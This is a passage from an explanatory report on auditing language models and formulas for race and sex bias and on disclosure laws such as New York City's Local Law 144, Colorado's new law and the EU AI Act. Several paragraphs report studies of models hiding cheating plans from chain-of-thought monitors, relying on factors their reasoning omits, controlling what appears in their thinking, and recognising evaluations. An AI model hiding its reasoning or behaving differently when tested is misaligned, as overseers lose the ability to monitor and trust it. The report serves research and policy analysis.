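The change reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. The loss in general ability varied: on a standard knowledge test, Mistral Small lost 0.1 points, while Gemma 3 12B fell from 73.2% to 69.5%. The directions came from names and explicit descriptions, but the change also shrank the gap between colleges. That supports the view that the models had inferred race from the college, since a preference based only on the college's reputation should have survived the change.

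Internal evidence can also show more than behaviour does. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compared how expert a model rated different groups of users with the reading level of its answers to them. The expertise ratings varied more between groups, including by social class, than the reading levels did, and the paper concludes that tests of behaviour underestimate the associations a model holds. But a model can hold an association without relying on it. In Tschantz's terms, it can have the capacity to recognise a woman's name without using it in the decision.

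Methods that examine a model's internals have so far covered few attributes. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black with white and male with female. Their method needs access to the model's weights, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep private for their leading models, so an outside auditor would need the developer's cooperation.

### Removing the reliance or only the mention

A developer embarrassed by an answer like Grok's could train the model to stop mentioning race. None of these studies trained a model only to do that and ran paired tests before and after, but there is evidence on related questions.

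The closest parallel is from computer programming, where Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model in 2025 whenever its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model hid its plans and kept cheating. Arcuschin and colleagues showed that an instruction alone can make a model rely on a factor without mentioning it. They told Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain factors and to keep this out of its reasoning, and their search method detected 34 of the 40 hidden preferences. They also found that a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, had as many biases in loan decisions that its reasoning did not mention as an ordinary model from the same family, so training a model to reason at length did not make its reasoning more complete.

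Telling a model to ignore race and gender works only partly. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested instructions not to discriminate, to ignore the attribute, and to guess what the decision would have been without it. These instructions narrowed the gaps between groups, but they often changed how readily the model said "yes" to anyone, and they moved its answers further from those it gave when the attribute was missing. A test that measures only group gaps would record this as an improvement.

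*Silenced Biases* (2025) raises a similar concern about models that have learned to refuse sensitive questions, because they can pass a fairness test by refusing to answer while the underlying association remains. One of its examples is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's biased choice of which prisoner was likely to reoffend.

There is also evidence that training can change a model's decisions. The models that Gao and colleagues tested could write only one word, so the shift from favouring white names to favouring Black names or neither can't be a change in what the models mention. They attribute the shift to the training that developers do after a model has learned from its initial text, but they didn't test that explanation. A developer could train a model on paired decisions and check the result with requests it had not seen in training. Training on the wording of the reasoning gives no assurance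 that the decisions have changed, and it would remove the evidence that made Grok easier to question.

### Late-2026 models and developers' own results

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 572 CVs for 11 jobs. They added one line to each CV giving the applicant's name, gender, ethnicity or region of origin. Neither model's scores or rankings changed significantly.

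Ul Haq and colleagues also ran the models repeatedly on unchanged CVs and found that an average run dropped 30% of the candidates on Luna's usual five-person shortlists and 18% of those on Sol's. An effect of the applicant's name would have to be large to detect amid that much random variation. They also tested JEV, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for fixed options without writing text and gives nearly the same answer every time. JEV showed statistically significant effects, but the largest was 0.37 points on a 100-point scale. A consistent model can therefore look more biased than an inconsistent one because its small effects are easier to measure.

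Developers also publish bias results, but often from a different kind of test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers political balance, elections and a benchmark called BBQ. One BBQ question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks which was forgetful. The right answer is "unknown" unless the text gives a clue.

| Mythos 5.1 on BBQ | Correct answers | Bias score (0 is neutral) |
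|---|---|---|
| No clue in the text | 100% | 0.03% |
| Clue in the text | 89.9% | −0.91% |

The negative score means that the model was slightly more likely to answer "unknown" when the right answer would confirm a stereotype. The results show that Mythos 5.1 rarely relies on a stereotype when it can decline to answer. But a model screening job applicants has to choose, and the card's bias section includes no paired test on hiring or lending. Developers know paired testing well. Karvonen and Marks based some of their tests on decision scenarios that Anthropic researchers published in 2023, and Marks works at Anthropic.

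The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its thinking. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. This control also makes a chain of thought that doesn't mention race less informative about whether the model relied on it.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the system card for the newer Mythos 5.2. A review of the model's internals found that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated safety audits, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much this changes behaviour, or in which direction. Those audits were not résumé tests, but an invented applicant may look just as artificial to the model,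 and a fair result would then be weaker evidence of how it treats real applicants.

### What an auditor gets

None of the methods for language models shows exactly how much race changes a result, as the multiplier in the kidney formula did for anyone who read it.

| Source of evidence | Access needed | What the auditor learns | What can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney multiplier | The published formula | The exact effect on every patient | Harm from rules outside the formula |
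| Chain of thought | The model's written answers | The reasons the model wrote down | Factors it used but left out |
| Paired test | Permission to send many requests | The average effect for one request and one model version | Other requests, and proxies nobody tested |
| Activations | The weights | Whether the model represents race, and what changes without it | Attributes nobody looked for |

Paired tests give the most useful evidence relative to the access they require, and an auditor can run them using the request the employer sends to the model. They work less well for explaining why one applicant was rejected. If the same résumé succeeds under another name, the difference may be due to chance, so an auditor would have to run both résumés many times on the version of the model the employer used. An employer that kept only the decision, or whose supplier has since replaced the model,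 could not reconstruct what happened.

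## What disclosure laws require and what they have produced

An auditor who wants to run paired tests on an employer's hiring model usually needs the employer's permission, because few laws give outsiders access. Most laws that concern race and sex in models require narrower disclosures, such as a list of inputs or a description of the tool's role. The table shows the law as of 5 December 2026.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must disclose | To whom | Status |
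|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health software rule | Developers of certified records systems | Facts about each tool, including use of race and sex | Selected hospital staff | Ends 28 December 2026 |
| US hospital duty | Hospitals and other health providers | Nothing, but they must look for tools that use race or sex | Nobody | In force |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Selection rates by sex and race | The public | In force since 2023 |
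| Colorado SB 26-189 | Employers and others making important decisions | The tool's role in a refusal | The person refused | Due to start 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Developers and users of listed systems | Technical documents, and an explanation on request | Regulators, customers and the person affected | Due to start 2 December 2027 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations making automated decisions | The logic behind the decision | The person affected | In force since 2018 |

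### The federal list for health software

Hospital records software often includes tools that advise doctors, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. American hospitals need federally certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so certification rules affect most of them. In January 2024 the federal health department finalized a rule requiring certified software to include a list of facts about each advisory tool its developer supplied.

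*Decision support interventions* (2024), the department's guide to the rule, lists the required disclosures. There were 13 items for tools based on published evidence, such as a clinical guideline, and nine of these covered whether the tool used race, ethnicity, sex, language or other personal facts. There were 31 items for predictive tools, covering the same nine inputs, the training data, the developer's efforts to reduce bias, and the results of fairness tests.

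The race line would have read "yes" for the old kidney equation, but a hospital committee would still have had to look up the multiplier and work out its effect near the transplant cut-off. For a programme like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the race line would have read "no". However, the developer would have had to state on the line describing the tool's output that the score predicted cost, which might have made a careful reader suspicious.

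The rule did not require developers to describe tools that a hospital had bought elsewhere, and it let them mark 11 of the 31 lines "not available", including the results of fairness tests on patients from outside the original data source. Only a limited set of users at each hospital could open the list, so patients and researchers had no right to see it.

Hospitals began receiving the lists at the start of 2025. In December 2025 the department proposed to abolish them (Federal Register, 2025). Developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or background to use the information, and had complained that technology companies outside the certification programme sold similar tools without having to provide it. The department also said it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened an entry. It had forecast savings of up to $3 billion over ten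 years from hospitals choosing better sepsis tools, but now found no sign of those savings.

The missing evidence proves less than the department suggested. The lists were inside private software, and the rule did not require anyone to report who had read them, so little public evidence would exist even if hospitals used them regularly. The lists had also existed for less than a year. But supporters of the rule could not name a hospital that had dropped a bad tool because of it.

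According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a large majority of public comments opposed the change, and some commenters argued that the lists' real readers were the committees that buy and check a hospital's tools. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the lists to nutrition labels. The comparison also suggests a problem, since most American shoppers in the research Fung and colleagues reviewed did not understand basic terms on food labels, though a hospital's purchasing committee should do better.

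The department finalized the repeal in October 2026. It takes effect on 28 December, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, GAO's report to Congress on the final rule. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) puts the savings at $1.55 billion for the whole rule, which also removes many requirements unrelated to prediction. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. Large hospital systems probably have the bargaining power to get them, but small rural hospitals may not.

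### The hospital's duty to look

Hospitals and other health providers are subject to a separate rule under the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) gives them an "ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they find. The duty took effect on 1 May 2025. It also covers paper flowcharts for sorting emergency patients, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

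The word "measure" limits the search. A hospital could list every tool with a race or sex term and never examine a score that predicts cost, because cost doesn't measure race. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a score.

Hospitals don't have to report what they find, so outsiders can't tell how many have looked. The transplant network, in contrast, required hospitals to certify that they had processed the waiting-time credits.

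In October 2025, in a case led by Tennessee, a federal court struck down the same 2024 rule's gender identity provisions. The health department (HHS, 2026) announced that the rule's core protections remain, and the requirement to search for race and sex inputs appears to be among them. It is unclear whether anyone will enforce it. The American College of Radiology reported that the department's changing priorities, reorganization and removal of online guidance had made its intentions less clear.

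The two federal rules complemented each other, because developers had to list the inputs and hospitals had to look for them. From 28 December, hospitals must still look for the inputs, but developers no longer have to list them. A hospital that asks a supplier whether a sepsis alert uses race may get no answer, and merely asking could then count as "reasonable efforts".

### New York City's bias audits

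New York City was the first place to make employers publish the results of bias tests on hiring software. According to Hogan Lovells' *United States of America*, Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates or assess staff for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, with fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

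The auditor calculates the percentage of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the percentage for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.6 has complied.

The city's rules also allow an audit to pool records from several employers that use the same tool, as long as an employer relying on the audit has contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Suppose the employer in the example joins four others, which together had 400 male and 400 female applicants and selected half of each group. The pooled selection rates are 50% for men (250 of 500) and 46% for women (230 of 500), and the ratio rises to 0.92. The first employer's own selection rates are unchanged, but the published audit no longer shows them.

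For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio of the two rates is 1. But the employer may interview only the top 20, and all of them could be men.

Few employers have published audits or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. Some of the others may have broken the law, but the researchers couldn't tell which, because the law covers only tools that largely determine the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that employers can properly treat themselves as exempt if human managers play the predominant role. This is a doubtful place to draw the line, because in the experiments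 with reviewers, people with full power to overrule a biased model often followed it.

Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may produce results that even, but an employer with a ratio of 0.6 has more reason than others to decide that its managers, rather than the tool, play the predominant role in hiring and that it need not publish. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

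The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection agency found one potential violation among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17. The agency had received only two complaints in about two years, and the city's helpline had misdirected most of the auditors' test calls. Applicants who never learn that software rejected them also have no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

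Fisher Phillips also describes proposed state laws that would close the loophole and let applicants sue both employers and the companies that sell the tools. Applicants would still find it hard to prove a violation without access to the tool, but a lawsuit would let them seek evidence through discovery.

### Colorado starts again

In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law that imposed a duty to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" and required organisations to assess the effects of systems that helped decide matters such as jobs and loans. It never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Goodwin attributes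 the retreat to fears of overregulation, and mentions the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own rules.

Colorado's new law requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers some rights, when a tool "materially influences" an important decision. An employer that rejects someone must describe the tool's role within 30 days, CFO Dive reports. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

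The phrase "materially influences" should cover more tools than New York City's test, because software can influence a decision that a manager formally makes. But a person who is refused will learn only about their own case, so a woman who reads that a model ranked her résumé in the bottom half can't tell whether it would have ranked a man's identical résumé higher. The 2024 law would have required the company to check this.

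### Europe's delayed rules and its older right

The EU's AI Act lists "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Developers must document how systems for these uses work, check their data for bias and give customers information that includes, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. People seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

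These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed them. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice people will probably have to wait until those dates to use it. A simple points formula may also fall outside the Act's definition of AI, and the Act's duties would then not cover the scores that are easiest to read.

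The GDPR has given people a narrower right since 2018. Anyone subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in the case of an Austrian whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of a credit score. The court held that a complex formula is not an adequate answer, and that a company can't refuse just by claiming a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

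The court added that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have produced a different result. This resembles a paired test on one individual, the reasoning the Finnish tribunal used in the Svea Ekonomi case. But if the company chooses which change to report, it can tell a rejected applicant that a higher income would have helped and leave out that a different sex would have too.

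The right also depends on how involved a human was in the decision. Austria's courts have held that advisers, not the score, determined the decisions about job seekers, so those job seekers would probably not have qualified for the right. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

Testing is its own difficulty in Europe, because the GDPR generally forbids organisations to process data on ethnic origin, religion or health. Sex and nationality are outside this ban, so an insurer can record a customer's sex more easily than a lender can record a borrower's ethnic group. The AI Act amendments widened an exception for finding and correcting bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the conditions:

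- the sensitive data must be strictly necessary;
- invented or anonymised data must be unable to do the job;
- the organisation must limit reuse and keep the data secure;
- it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

The exception used to cover only developers of high-risk systems, but it now extends to other systems and to the organisations that use them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It allows testing without requiring it.

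These conditions favour paired tests, which use invented applicants and so don't require anyone's real ethnicity. Comparing how often a tool rejects real people from different groups does require it, as does measuring a proxy effect. Deleting the data protects people's privacy but prevents later auditors from checking whether the correction worked. The American transplant network could restore lost waiting time only because hospitals had kept each patient's race and old test results.

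### Choosing what to disclose

Any disclosure rule gives the model's owner an incentive to evade it. The table compares five rule designs by the kinds of reliance on race or sex they detect and the easiest way to evade each.

| Disclosure | Catches direct use? | Catches proxies? | Catches unverbalized bias? | Easiest way to hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of inputs | Yes, in a formula | Only obvious ones | No | Swap the attribute for a proxy |
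| Full weights | Yes, with its size | Sometimes, by comparing versions | No | Replace the formula with unscored judgment |
| Results by group | Only if it leaves a gap | Only if they leave a gap | Only if it leaves a gap | Pool the data, or claim to be exempt |
| Paired tests | Yes | Only those the tester varies | Yes | Pick easy cases, or train the model on the test |
| Access for independent auditors | Yes | Yes, with data on the attribute | Yes | Keep few records, or choose a lenient auditor |

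An input list is easy to produce and hard to misreport, and it would have revealed the race terms in most of the medical formulas. It is nearly useless for a language model, where the accurate entry is "the applicant's résumé". After 2019, California insurers' lists would have omitted sex without showing that the weight on pickup trucks, a proxy for sex, had risen.

**Weights** showed that rise only because insurers had to file them every year. Publishing a language model's weights would help researchers who can run the model, but no one could find race by reading them. Requiring weights to be published also makes formulas less attractive than committees and chatbots, which have no readable weights. Michigan's undergraduate college switched from a formula to human reviewers after *Gratz*.

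**Reporting results by group** is the only one of the first four designs likely to have caught the problem with the health programme that predicted cost. It can reveal a disparity whatever the cause, but it can't identify the cause. New York's experience suggests that each employer should publish its own figures, and that the law should cover any tool that influences the decision, so that employers with bad results can't exempt themselves. Even then, an employer under pressure to reach an impact ratio of 0.8 might select extra women or minority applicants to balance the figures, which American law can treat as disparate treatment.

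Paired tests suit language models best, but the result depends on the request. Karvonen and Marks found almost no gap in interview rates with one request, but gaps of up to 12 points after they added realistic company details to it. A supplier that tests its model with a simple request could publish an accurate result that is a poor guide to how the model behaves with an employer's instructions. The test should use the employer's own instructions, and some test cases should stay secret so that developers can't train the model to pass them.

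**Independent auditors** can do all of this without exposing trade secrets or making the model easier to game. The reviewers who found the worst mistakes in the federal prison score used data and code that the public had not examined. But the public must trust the auditor, and an auditor who reports only to the owner or a regulator may change very little.

Nonalgorithmic describes a recent example that doesn't involve race. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, is running a trial in which AI companies help judge requests for treatment. In the first three months, the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over problems such as late decisions, but didn't tell the public. The records came out through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review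 of the rest raised the figure to 84%, which means they reversed more than half of the AI's non-approvals. Without this information, patients whose requests the AI had held up couldn't know that the problem was common.

For a points formula, the best combination seems to be published weights and results by group. For a language model, it seems to be paired tests and results by group, with an auditor who can rerun both and must publish the findings, but no current law requires that combination.

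### Should firms that test get legal protection?

A company that tests its model for discrimination may produce the best evidence against itself, so its lawyers can reasonably advise it not to test. Some people therefore want the law to protect companies that test and report what they find.

Since 1996, American credit law has let lenders keep the results of some voluntary tests from regulators and plaintiffs, provided they correct any likely violation. The protection covers tests that create new information, such as sending people to pose as borrowers, but not analysis of existing loan files. Paired tests on a language model would seem to qualify. But a lender loses the protection if it publishes the results, so a law that encourages testing also discourages disclosure.

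Colorado's 2024 law would have given a company a defence against the attorney general if it had found a violation through its own testing, fixed it and followed a recognised framework for managing risk. The state repealed the law before anyone could learn whether the defence would lead to more testing.

The main argument for protection is that plaintiffs lose little, because most of these results would never exist without it. Protection could also remove the legal risk that Yang and Dobbie see in using race data to eliminate proxy effects.

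Opponents answer that people harmed by a model should not lose their claims because its owner measured the harm. Protecting companies that test also rewards the appearance of testing. An employer could buy a pooled audit, post a ratio of 0.92, and use it to fight claims from women it had rejected, even if its own ratio for women was 0.6. If the law requires testing, companies don't need a reward for doing it. Not testing also carries legal risk, since Massachusetts faulted the student lender Earnest for failing to test its models.

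Opponents have a stronger case against shielding companies from compensation claims than against shielding them from punishment. A rule could spare companies fines, and bar plaintiffs from using the decision to test as evidence of intent, if the company publishes the full results, corrects the model by a deadline and tells the people affected. Those people could still recover their losses. A company that found a problem and kept the model unchanged would get no protection. This rule would reduce the legal risk of testing but not remove it, and some companies would probably still prefer not to know, which is a reason to combine the protection with a duty to test, at least for hiring and credit.

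### A disclosure entry for a hiring assistant

The entry below is for an invented retailer that uses a language model to choose which applicants to phone. The figures are also invented, but they are consistent with one another.

| Line | Entry | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Supplier's model of 1 August 2026; instructions last changed 3 September | A test result applies to one version |
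| Task | Judges the résumé against the job advert and recommends a call or no call | Shows what the model is predicting |
| Role of staff | Recruiters see the recommendation first and changed 5% of them | Replaces "a human decides" with a number |
| Information used | Whole résumé, including name, college and dates | Shows which proxies could matter |
| Paired test, sex | 10,000 pairs: only the woman recommended in 180, only the man in 120 | Catches direct use |
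| Repeat test | Same résumé sent twice: answer changed in 240 of 10,000 cases | Shows how much is chance |
| Paired test, race | 10,000 pairs: only the Black-named applicant recommended in 148, only the white-named one in 152 | Catches direct use |
| Written reasons | Cited the applicant's sex in 2 of the 300 pairs that differed | Shows whether the reasoning can be trusted |
| Proxy test | A one-year career break lowers the recommendation rate by 8 points; 35% of women and 10% of men have one | Measures a likely proxy |
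| Results by sex | Recommended 300 of 1,200 women (25%) and 450 of 1,500 men (30%); 800 did not state their sex | Shows gaps from any cause |
| Results by race | Recommended 24% of Black and 27% of white applicants; 900 did not state their race | Shows gaps from any cause |
| Changes | Removed "prefer continuous employment" from the instructions on 3 September; effect of a career break fell from 14 points to 8 | Lets readers follow corrections |
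| Independent check | State auditor reran the tests with secret cases; full findings published | Makes the figures harder to fake |
| Records | Résumé, instructions, answer and model version kept for four years | Allows the employer to find and compensate people later |

In the paired test, the model's decisions differed within 300 of the 10,000 pairs and favoured women by a net 60 pairs, or 0.6 points. McNemar's test gives 59² / 300, or about 11.6, which is too large to put down to luck. The repeat test suggests that about 240 of the 300 disagreements are ordinary randomness, which leaves about 60 due to the change of sex. The model's reasons mentioned sex in only two of the 300, so a recruiter who read them would have missed nearly all of the effect.

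Yet the model recommended 25% of women and 30% of men. Someone who saw only these rates might accuse the retailer of marking women down for being women, even though the paired test showed a small advantage for them. Career breaks explain about 2 points of the 5-point gap, because women are 25 percentage points more likely to have had one and a break lowers the chance of being recommended by 8 points. The retailer would have to show that a past break predicts worse work in its shops, or tell the model to ignore breaks and run the test again.

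The other 3 points could come from other proxies, from real differences in experience or from the applicants who did not state their sex. The auditor has the résumés and could investigate. The auditor should also have the exact instructions and the test cases, but the public entry can omit them because applicants and developers could use them to game the result.

The supplier could fill in the lines on the model's version and repeat test for all its customers, which would keep costs down for small employers. The employer has to fill in the lines on instructions, recruiters and results, because two employers using the same model can treat applicants very differently.
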